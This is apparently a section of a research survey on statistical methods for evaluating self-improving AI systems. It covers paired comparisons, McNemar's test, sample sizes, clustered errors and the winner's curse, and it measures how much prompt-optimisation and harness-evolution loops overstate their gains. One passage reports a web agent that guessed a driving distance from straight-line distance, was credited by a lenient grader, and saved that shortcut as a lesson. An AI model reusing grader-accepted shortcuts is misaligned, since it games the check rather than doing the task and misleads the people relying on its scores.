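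The expansion rate is meant to show whether training gives a model new abilities. It takes the problems that the original model failed in all 128 attempts and measures the share that the trained model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the frozen model, which had received no training, solved 7 of the 25 problems it had previously failed, an expansion rate of 0.280.

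If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a $0.99^{128}$, or 28%, chance of failing 128 times in a row. In the next 128 attempts, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, even if its ability hasn't changed. The statistic selects problems on which the model was unlucky at first, then counts these later successes as a new ability.

All seven of these successes were single correct answers, so requiring at least two reduced the false rate on this comparison to zero. However, every training run began with an evaluation of the same untrained model, which gave the researchers 11 independent evaluations and 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across those pairs, the false rate with two required successes was 0.058. One majority-vote run had a rate of 0.048, which would have looked like a small but real expansion if the false rate had been assumed to be zero. A few extra evaluations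 would not have been enough to estimate the false rate reliably, since estimates from sets of four ranged from 0.022 to 0.098.

Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the threshold. They pooled the 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and used Fisher's exact test to check whether each trained model's result was surprisingly good for an unchanged model. Suppose the baseline has no successes and the trained model has two in 128. If nothing has changed, the chance that both successes fall among the trained model's 128 of the 1,536 total attempts is about 0.7%. With a baseline of only 128 attempts, the trained model would need seven successes to pass the test. They also corrected for testing 60 problems at once. The test found no improvements when they held out each of the 11 untrained evaluations in turn and treated it as the "trained" result.

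In the AIME results, the right-hand column covers 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three seeds | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 1 |
| Distillation, three seeds | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
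| None (11 held-out evaluations) | – | 0 |

Distillation clearly helped with problems that the model could rarely solve, and by more than its larger overall gain would predict. Self-training did little for them. Of the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, distillation improved five over all seeds and majority-vote training improved two, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether either method can create an entirely new ability.

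Self-training did have real effects elsewhere. On 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them about half the time, STaR gained 149 problems and lost 106, and its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Majority-vote training gained 145 and lost 88. A frozen model with the same number of evaluations typically gained 10 and lost 8, so noise cannot explain most of the gains or losses. The counts would be lower on an ordinary test, because these problems were especially likely to switch between solved and unsolved. All the results come from one small model and a short course of training.

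### When the order of the tasks decides the result

Some agents improve by writing notes after each task on what they learned and reading them before later tasks. A lucky success or a misleading failure can therefore affect every later task, even though the process never compares a candidate with an incumbent.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks, while ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from both successes and failures. They tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on three benchmarks: WebArena (812 tasks on ordinary websites), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also require interpreting images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). They ran each method three times from an empty memory and compared it with the same agent without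 a memory.

In the usual task order, ReasoningBank raised the success rate on WebArena by 1.5 points, from 54.8% to 56.3%. With three runs of each agent, the p-value was 0.23, so chance could easily explain the difference. With six runs of each, it was 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. A run cost about $25, so more runs would not have been expensive.

The researchers then shuffled the tasks. In two random orders, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, on average 4.5 points below the agent with no memory. That agent's score on all 812 tasks varies by only about one point from run to run, so the drop is too large to be ordinary noise. The usual order tends to start with easy tasks, perhaps because the people who wrote the benchmark wrote those first. An agent can then fill its memory with working methods before it reaches the hard tasks.

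The reversal did not happen on VisualWebArena, where ReasoningBank scored slightly above the agent without a memory in all three orders. Two shuffles are also a small sample. But two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also fell below their own no-memory scores on WebArena in one of the shuffled orders. Users' requests arrive in no particular order, so a claim that memory helps them needs an average over many orders.

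Ye and colleagues also argue that memory amplifies run-to-run variation. The standard deviation across three runs was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for example, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

This evidence is weaker than the count alone would make it seem, because a standard deviation from three runs is imprecise. The most extreme case is a group of 158 administrative tasks in SCUBA, where the standard deviation rose sevenfold with Agent Workflow Memory, from 0.30 points to 2.09. Without a memory, the agent solved 39.2% of these tasks at least once in three runs but only 13.9% all three times, so 25.3% gave mixed results. A task with solve probability $x$ gives mixed results in three runs with probability $3x(1-x)$, so the average of $x(1-x)$ is about 0.084. The run-to-run standard deviation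 should then be about $\sqrt{0.084/158}$, or 2.3 points. The three runs without a memory happened to have unusually similar scores, and the standard deviation with memory is close to the expected value. With the other two models, the standard deviation rose in seven of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and five of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly what chance would produce.

However, the agent could plausibly amplify noise by saving lessons from lucky successes and grading errors. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a driving distance from the straight-line distance between two points. The grader occasionally accepted the resulting answer, and the agent saved the trick as a lesson. The earlier that happened in a run, the more often the agent used the trick later. Faulty grading had a similar effect. In one task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent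 "$0.00", but the grader required "0" and marked it wrong. The agent then saved a note about checking the customer's other accounts.

The researchers tried to prevent such mistakes by giving the memory-writing model the grading criteria, error messages from the website and a clearer description of what the agent could do. This raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order, but in both shuffled orders the agent still did worse than it had with no memory.

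## Why should the old and new versions be compared on the same tasks?

Suppose the old version of a system solves 120 of 200 tasks (60%) and the new version solves 130 (65%). To judge the five-point gain, we also need to know whether both versions attempted the same 200 tasks and, if they did, how often their results differed.

### The variance of a difference

If each version attempted its own random sample of tasks, the scores are independent and their variances add. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the solve rates of the incumbent and the candidate,

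$$\text{unpaired standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24+0.2275}{200}} = 4.8 \text{ points}.$$

The gain is about one standard error. If the versions were equally good, a gain at least this large would occur about 15% of the time (a one-sided p-value of about 0.15).

On shared tasks, much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Suppose the 200 results break down like this:

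| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent solves | 113 | 7 |
| Incumbent fails | 17 | 63 |

The two versions agree on 176 of the 200 tasks, so the gain comes entirely from the 24 discordant tasks, each solved by only one version. The candidate solves 17 of these and the old version solves the other 7, a net gain of 10 tasks, or five percentage points.

Let $q$ be the discordant share of tasks and $\Delta$ the gain. On each task, the candidate's result minus the incumbent's is 1, 0 or −1. The square of this difference is 1 on discordant tasks and 0 on the rest, so its average is $q$. Subtracting the squared mean gives a variance per task of $q - \Delta^2$, and therefore

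$$\text{paired standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12-0.0025}{200}} = 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

Pairing halves the standard error without any extra model calls. The benefit depends on how often the versions agree. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on 47% of tasks instead of 12%, and the standard error would be 4.8 points, the same as without pairing.

Much of the current advice on these comparisons comes from Miller, who recommended pairing in 2024 but illustrated it with invented models. Wang has since measured the benefit on more than 100,000 pairs of real models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference between two models is about the same as that of a single model's score. In the example that would be 3.5 points, less than a third below the unpaired standard error. A candidate in a loop usually resembles its incumbent more closely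 than these models resemble each other. For rewrites of one instruction, Hu and Tang found variances per task between about 0.03 and 0.2, which would give standard errors of 1.2 to 3.2 points on 200 tasks.

### McNemar's test

The usual test for paired right-or-wrong results dates from a 1947 paper by the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It ignores the tasks on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each discordant task is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The p-value is then the chance of at least 17 heads in 24 tosses:

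$$p = \sum_{k=17}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24} = 0.032.$$

The same scores gave a p-value of 0.15 without pairing. The paired test's two-sided p-value, which also counts equally large losses, is 0.064. A developer who only wants to know whether the candidate is better can use the one-sided test, but should choose it before seeing the results.

The two totals are not enough to calculate this p-value. Scores of 60% and 65% could also come from 10 wins and no losses, which gives a p-value of 0.001, or from 30 wins and 20 losses, which gives 0.10. Checking a claimed gain therefore requires each version's result on each task. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free library that takes a table of these results and uses the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 discordant tasks and an approximation otherwise. Sequential versions of the test, such as the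 one *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) builds into a loop, can stop early when the evidence is strong.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real gain of a given size. To detect a gain of $\delta$ with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

tasks, where $v$ is the variance per task: $q-\delta^2$ for a paired comparison and $p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)$ for an unpaired one. With 10% discordant tasks, detecting a two-point gain takes about 1,950 tasks. Without pairing, at around 50% accuracy, it takes about 9,800 tasks for each version.

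By this standard, even the paired example has too few tasks. If the true gain were five points and 12% of tasks were discordant, a test on 200 tasks would detect the gain only a little more than half the time, and 80% power would take about 370 tasks. The required number of tasks scales with $1/\delta^2$, so small gains are impractical to detect. Zhang and Li's loop accepted one edit for a gain of 0.1 points. With 10% discordant tasks and one answer per task, detecting a gain that small would take about 785,000 tasks.

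The common rule of thumb that a benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions comes from a worked example by Miller that contains an error. Miller calculates that it takes 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models whose scores on each question have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is $2/12 - 2 \times 0.5/12 = 1/12$, but Miller uses 1/9. The correct number is about 727. The example also leaves out run-to-run noise, so the number needed is often higher than either figure.

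### When the task set is small

All the standard errors so far rely on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that an average of many independent results roughly follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation works on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. For a single model on 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger on smaller benchmarks, and it also affected paired comparisons. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, did poorly too.

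The failure is clearest when two versions agree on all 16 tasks in a selection set. The estimated $q$ is then zero, so the interval has zero width and implies that the versions are exactly equally good. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method instead. It draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from a broad prior, weights each combination by how probable it makes the paired results, and computes the interval from the weighted draws. In their simulations, this gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

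McNemar's exact test is also valid on small sets, but these often have too few discordant tasks for a significant result. A candidate that wins all $d$ discordant tasks gets a one-sided p-value of $1/2^d$, the lowest possible, so it needs at least five discordant tasks to get below 0.05. If 12% of tasks are discordant, a 16-task set has about two.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a case from a competition for coding agents in which a new agent design solved 20 of 30 tasks and the reference agent solved 17. Their results differed on three tasks, all solved by the new design, but the two-sided p-value was 0.25. On 40 further tasks, a revised version of the design solved 19 and the reference agent solved 20.

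### Repeated runs and related tasks

When a developer runs each version several times per task, the usual approach is to average the results for each task and then take the difference between the versions. For $K$ runs per version, the variance of the gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right),$$

where $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gain varies between tasks, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average run-to-run variances of the two versions. Pairing removes the shared difficulty of the tasks but not the run-to-run noise, so it works best together with repetition.

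According to Wang, two typical models at 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable at the 5% level without pairing or averaging. Either method alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the same 500 software tasks. The unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. That average treats neighbouring checkpoints as repeated runs of one model, which is reasonable only if the model changes little between them.

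Repeated runs do not count as extra tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two agent configurations with three runs on each of five tasks. The analysis reduced the runs to five paired differences, one per task, and found a gain of 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. With only five differences, the interval must extend 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean. An interval based on the usual large-sample multiplier of 1.96 would have excluded zero, making the gain appear statistically significant.

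Related tasks create a similar problem. An agent that learns how one software repository runs its tests may solve several tasks from that repository at once. The tasks then form a cluster, and 10 of them provide less evidence than 10 unrelated ones. The clustered standard error handles this by adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

$$\text{clustered standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\Delta)\Big)^2},$$

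where $d_i$ is the difference on task $i$ and $c$ runs over the clusters. Suppose the 200 tasks come from 20 repositories with 10 tasks each. If nine of the candidate's wins are in one repository and eight in another, while its seven losses are in seven others, the standard error rises from 2.4 points to 6.1. The five-point gain is then weak evidence of an improvement on other repositories. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a real model's score.

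This formula is unreliable with few clusters, so Nguyen uses the wild cluster bootstrap. This method assumes no real gain, randomly flips the sign of all the differences in a repository together, and recalculates the test statistic. The p-value is the share of 9,999 rounds that produced a result at least as strong as the real one.

Nguyen combined this test with several other conditions, including a minimum gain of 3.45 points, and simulated the whole rule on 200 tasks from 20 repositories. The rule passed candidates with no effect at most 0.5% of the time. That rate rose to 8% for candidates that broke a fifth of the repositories but offset the losses on the others, and to 41% if someone dropped the worst tasks after seeing the results. The rule would detect an evenly spread gain of about five points roughly 90% of the time, but a gain confined to four repositories only 25% of the time.

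### Pairing whole loops

Testing a finished product, such as a prompt, requires different evidence from testing the method that produced it. A developer can test a product by running it repeatedly on a set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and a one-point difference takes 36. To test the method, the developer has to rerun the improvement loop, and each rerun counts as one observation, however many tasks are used to score its product.

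Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured this with 1,030 runs of seven methods that improve an agent's prompts, memory or harness. If $\tau^2$ is the variance in true quality between the products of different reruns, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance from scoring one product, then comparing two methods takes

$$N = \frac{2 \times 7.85\,(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}{\delta^2}$$

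reruns of each. Scoring the same product more often reduces only $\sigma^2$. The standard deviation $\tau$ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark.

The researchers also collected 171 results from nine papers, in which the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about five reruns per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Only six of the results were averages over more than one run of the loop, and none included an estimate of variance. With one run per method on Terminal-Bench, a developer would pick the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing at random.

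Developers can also pair loops by running both methods with the same random seeds and taking the difference for each seed. Hu and Tang did this with eight seeds when they compared selection sets of 16 and 256 tasks. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, the larger set raised the held-out gain of a seven-billion-parameter model by 6.4 points. The paired standard error was 0.7 points, and the separate results imply an unpaired one of about 0.9. For a smaller model, pairing lowered the standard error from about 3.0 points to 2.6. These reductions are much smaller than the one from sharing tasks in the 200-task example, presumably because two loops with the same seed soon make different choices.

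### Scores from different tests

The most common unpaired comparison uses a baseline copied from another paper. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Only the total scores were available, so the analysis had to be unpaired. After correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. A paired analysis would probably have found more of these gaps significant. The table also does not show whether all the scores came from the same evaluation software or some came from the developers' own reports, a problem that pairing could not have fixed.

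Even when both versions attempt the same tasks, a difference in test conditions can change the score more than a difference in method does. Zeng and colleagues tested 100 sets of written advice for an agent on ten Terminal-Bench tasks. The average success rate was 39.7% with the benchmark's own time limits and 49.2% with a two-hour limit. A developer who gave only the candidate the longer limit would see a gain of 9.5 points from the extra time alone, nearly three times the median margin in the published results.

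Prompts can cause the same problem. In 27 cases where a method had gained more than three points, the researchers added one sentence to the original prompt, often about the answer format the grader expected. That sentence alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain. A fair baseline should therefore get the same formatting instructions as the candidate.

The session can also affect the score, because a busy server may cause more timeouts. Nguyen ran identical agent files on the same ten tasks on two hardware set-ups, and the agent solved six tasks on one set-up and three on the other. Putting both versions in a single job queue and alternating between them means they run under the same server load and at the same time of day.

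### Re-scoring the incumbent

Many self-improvement loops break the pairing by storing the current version's score from the round it won, when luck probably helped it, and comparing later candidates with that score. *AgentGA* (2026), a system that evolves programs, scores each version by the best of all the attempts recorded in its workspace and does not check winners with a separate run. Each new version must therefore beat the best of several noisy scores.

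An old score is especially misleading when the new candidate faces new tasks. The guessing system that tried 99 useless rewrites ended with a recorded score of about 62.5%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Suppose the next candidate has a true accuracy of 55% and answers 100 new questions. It will beat the recorded score only about 7% of the time. If the guessing system answers the same new questions, the better candidate will score higher about three times in four.

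Scoring both versions on the same new tasks removes the luck in the choice of tasks as well as the luck in the old version's answers, while rerunning the old version on its old tasks removes only the latter. The number of extra evaluations is modest when each generation has several candidates. With four candidates, adding the old version means 25% more evaluations.

*StraTune* (2026), a method for revising an agent's written skills, compares each candidate with the current skill on the same tasks. It requires a sufficient average gain and rejects any candidate with more regressions than improvements. The second rule is redundant for right-or-wrong tasks, because a positive average gain already means more improvements than regressions. It can matter when tasks give partial credit, because one large improvement could outweigh many small regressions in the average. A candidate that passes must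 then show a gain over the current skill in a second check.

Re-scoring is harder in systems that keep an archive of many versions, each tested on a different subset of tasks. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) proposes a statistical model that converts these partial scores into estimates on a common scale. The loop then doesn't have to retest old versions, but the accuracy of the comparison depends on the accuracy of the model.

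It is less clear that re-scoring leads a loop to better final versions. Researchers have long studied this question in evolutionary computation, which searches for solutions by random variation and selection. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) explains that re-scoring smooths out noise but takes time. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) re-scores the current solution in every round so that a lucky old score doesn't lock it in.

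*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) found the opposite on a standard test problem, in which the score of a string of bits is the number of 1s before the first 0. The algorithm that kept its old scores took about as long at higher noise levels as at low ones, and it tolerated noise better than the one that re-scored. Random bit errors usually lower a good string's score in this problem, so old scores are rarely too high by luck. Benchmark noise is often more symmetric, so the result may not apply to benchmarks.

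The little evidence from language-model loops is also discouraging. In one setting with three seeds, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set in every generation, and the final held-out gain did not increase. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused tasks did make the reported gain more accurate, reducing its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used to test candidates.

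### Choosing the best of many

Pairing changes the standard error of a gain but not the gain itself. The candidate in the 200-task example is five points ahead whether or not the analysis is paired. If it was chosen as the best of 20 candidates, the winner's curse inflates that five-point gain, and pairing cannot correct for this.

Suppose all 20 candidates are useless and each differs from the incumbent on 12% of the tasks. If half of the noise variance is specific to each candidate, as in Hu and Tang's runs, the best of them will show a gain of about three points on average. McNemar's p-value of 0.032 is valid for one candidate the developer chose in advance. If the 20 tests were independent, the chance that at least one useless candidate would do this well could be as high as 48%. The chance is somewhat lower when the candidates are all compared with the same incumbent. Reusing the tasks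 in later generations also invalidates the p-value, because earlier results on those tasks have already shaped the candidates.

Nguyen tested three changes to a small coding agent. The changed versions scored 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points higher than the unchanged agent on the same 48 tasks. When each was compared with the unchanged agent on a shared set of new tasks, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. The third difference had a one-sided p-value of 0.04, above the 0.025 threshold that Nguyen had set in advance.

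## How far do reported gains exceed real ones in loops that were checked?

On new tasks, Nguyen's three changed agents lost between 1 and 6.5 points of their measured gains, but three cases are too few to show how much of a gain usually disappears. In October 2026, Hu and Tang published the most systematic attempt to measure this.

### Loops that start from one sentence

The main study used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models rewrote their own instructions for TREC, a task of sorting questions into 50 types. The smaller model also did this for Banking77, a set of customer messages in 77 categories, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Each greedy loop ran for 20 generations of four candidates, with a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 tasks. Hu and Tang ran every combination with eight random seeds and scored the results on 600 held-out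 tasks.

In Hu and Tang's earlier exploratory runs, the mistakes shown to the proposer came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the proposer more to learn from. In the main study, the mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run, but finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete.

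The table gives the average real gain, measured on held-out tasks, and the inflation of the final instruction's score, both in points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 tasks | 64 | 256 | Inflation, 16 tasks | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
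| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four rows, but not on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the loop's selection score rose by 12.5 points on average, but held-out accuracy did not improve.

On TREC, a larger selection set also produced better instructions. Increasing it from 16 tasks to 256 added 10.5 points to the smaller model's real gain, and seven of the eight seeds improved. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. The loops gained little on GSM8K with selection sets of any size, so there were few good candidates to find through better scoring.

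The large real gains on TREC partly reflect a poor starting point. With its one-sentence instruction, the smaller model got only 10.5% of the held-out questions right. The larger model started at 37.2%, and a handwritten 141-word glossary of the labels raised it to 54.5%, nearly as much as the loops did. The same glossary barely helped the smaller model, whose best evolved instructions also contained worked examples and rules about the output format.

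Two flaws in the held-out measurements mattered little. Twelve TREC questions appeared both in the held-out set and in the pool the loops drew tasks from, but removing them barely changed the results. On GSM8K, the held-out score of the unchanged starting instruction varied between 61.0% and 64.3% from run to run, because the server's batching altered some answers. Hu and Tang scored the final GSM8K instructions three more times and reached the same conclusions.

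A stronger proposer increased the real gains without making the selection scores more accurate. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the smallest model, real gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points, but with 16 selection tasks, inflation was still 14 to 22 points across the three benchmarks.

### Predicted and observed overstatement

The winner's-curse formula needs to know how much candidates truly differ, and predicting the overstatement of an accepted change also requires their average effect. Hu and Tang estimated both from pilot runs in which they had scored every candidate on held-out tasks. They fixed these values before the main study and later compared the predictions with the 72 changes that loops accepted in their first generation:

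| Selection tasks | Predicted overstatement (points) | Observed overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The close match at 16 tasks comes from averaging settings whose errors run in opposite directions. For the smaller model on TREC, the prediction was 5.9 points and the observed value was 1.9. On Banking77, the prediction was 7.0 and the observed value was 12.9. These averages cover only six and four accepted changes, respectively, so chance may explain much of the error. The theory gives roughly the right size, but a developer could not rely on it to correct a single loop's score.

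Later changes, accepted against an incumbent that had already won on the same tasks, had their gains overstated by less than the theory predicts for fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the overstatement was 5.2 points instead of 9.7, which is consistent with lock-in. The overstatements still add up, because each one carries over into the next incumbent's score. The 16-task loops accepted about two changes each, and the overstatements totaled about 14 points per loop. More than half of the inflation appeared within the first three generations.

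Inflation fell faster than the noise did. Using 16 times as many tasks cuts the standard error to a quarter, but average inflation late in the runs fell to an eighth, from 13.6 points to 1.7 (after subtracting the starting instruction's own inflation). The formula for the best of several candidates explains why. With $s$ for the spread of true effects and $e_\eta$ for the noise specific to each candidate, the overstatement simplifies to

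$$\frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}}\,\kappa_K.$$

Suppose enough tasks were added to cut the noise in each candidate's score to a quarter. If the candidates barely differ, the excess of the winner's reported gain over its real gain is proportional to the noise, so it would also fall to a quarter. If they differ by much more than the noise, the excess is proportional to the square of the noise and would fall to a sixteenth. Extra tasks make each score more precise and also make it less likely that luck decides the winner.

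### Loops that start from a good instruction

Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, the model gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77, whatever the size of the selection set. The first generation produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so the 19 that followed added at most 10% of it.

Most developers start with a prompt that already works reasonably well. To imitate this, Hu and Tang restarted the loop from the final instruction of one of its earlier runs, which scored 63.5% on TREC and 65.0% on Banking77. Only 5% of the rewrites that followed raised the score on TREC. On Banking77, 45% did, but only 5% raised it by more than two points.

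With 16 selection tasks and four seeds, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 tasks, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8. The 16-task loops inflated their gains no more than the earlier runs did, but they made almost no real gain.

The statistical case is weaker than these figures might suggest. Hu and Tang planned to compare the inflation of the final instructions, but with four seeds the difference between small and large selection sets was not significant on either benchmark. They then added four seeds. They also began measuring overstatement, because the starting instruction's score varied a lot between 16-task sets. Over all eight seeds, the overstatement with 16 tasks was 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77, and with 256 tasks it was about 1.5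 on both. They call the combined significance tests exploratory because they made some of these choices after seeing results.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

The same problem appears in two widely available prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA adds to its pool of prompts during the search, whereas MIPROv2 first writes a fixed list of instructions, then searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both optimizers with five seeds per condition, using Qwen3.5-4B to answer the questions and a 27-billion-parameter model to write the prompts.

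Hu and Tang measured the error in the validation score, a number that a user might mistake for the result. Their measurements do not call GEPA's published results into question, because Agrawal and colleagues reported its accuracy on separate test sets. The table gives average gains in points. The first three rows use a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and the "good start" rows begin from a program that GEPA had already optimised.

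| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 tasks | Real, 16 tasks | Reported, 256 tasks | Real, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, TREC, good start | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77, good start | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
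| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16 tasks, the gain in GEPA's validation score was twice the real gain. The final prompt's inflated score accounted for 14.1 points of the 19.6-point overstatement. The other 5.5 points arose because the starting prompt happened to do badly on those tasks.

GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the validation set. Scoring a rewrite takes less work on a small set, so within the same budget GEPA could try about ten times as many rewrites with 16 tasks as with 256. Trying more rewrites seems to have made up for choosing among them less reliably. A small set can therefore be reasonable for finding a prompt, even though its score estimates the gain poorly. Longer searches did not improve the estimate. In new 16-task runs on TREC with 2,250 scored answers, the reported gain was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5.

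MIPROv2 isolates the effect of selection more cleanly, because it chose from nearly the same list of instructions whether it used 16 tasks or 256. On TREC, choosing with 256 tasks doubled the real gain and gave a better result with all five seeds. On Banking77, the 16-task version reported an improvement but returned prompts slightly worse than the original.

The theory was less accurate for these optimizers than for the simple loops. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size, probably because GEPA also uses validation scores to decide which prompts enter its pool. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 tasks, the predicted overstatement was 9.0 points and the observed overstatement was 5.5.

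### Coding agents and larger models

Hu and Tang's experiments cover only written instructions for tasks that a model answers in one go. The largest model has 27 billion parameters, and no task requires an agent to write software or use tools. The worst figures come from small sets of 16 tasks, though the *TDAD* project used sets of 5 to 25 to improve its coding tool.

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for agents. Its loop used Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite the harness around a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Luo and colleagues ran every task three times and screened the candidates with a significance test. The table shows the final harness's gains in points.

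| Benchmark | Gain on selection tasks | Gain on held-out tasks | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 6.3 | 9.3 | −3.0 |
| LiveCode (programming) | 21.0 | 13.7 | 7.3 |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 12.7 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.2 |
| GDPval (office work) | 8.4 | 9.2 | −0.8 |
| AppWorld (operating apps) | 17.8 | 15.4 | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 13.9 | 5.1 | 8.8 |

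The average gain was 13.7 points on the selection tasks and 11.2 on the held-out ones, so most of the improvement was real. The overstatement of about 2.6 points is much closer to Hu and Tang's results with 256 tasks than to those with 16. The individual rows are less certain. SWE-bench, for example, had 101 selection tasks but only 26 held-out ones, and the standard error of its held-out gain was about 6.5 points. Its 8.8-point overstatement could be due to selection bias, chance or both.

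Luo and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same benchmarks, and its LiveCode result looks much more like those of the 16-task loops. It chose the best of 15 generations from one attempt at each of 15 tasks. The winner solved 11 tasks (73%) in that attempt and 53% when the researchers evaluated it again. On Omni-MATH, its selected version scored 1.1 points lower than the original on held-out tasks. These were the researchers' own runs of a competing method, but the LiveCode drop is about what one would expect from picking a winner on so few tasks.

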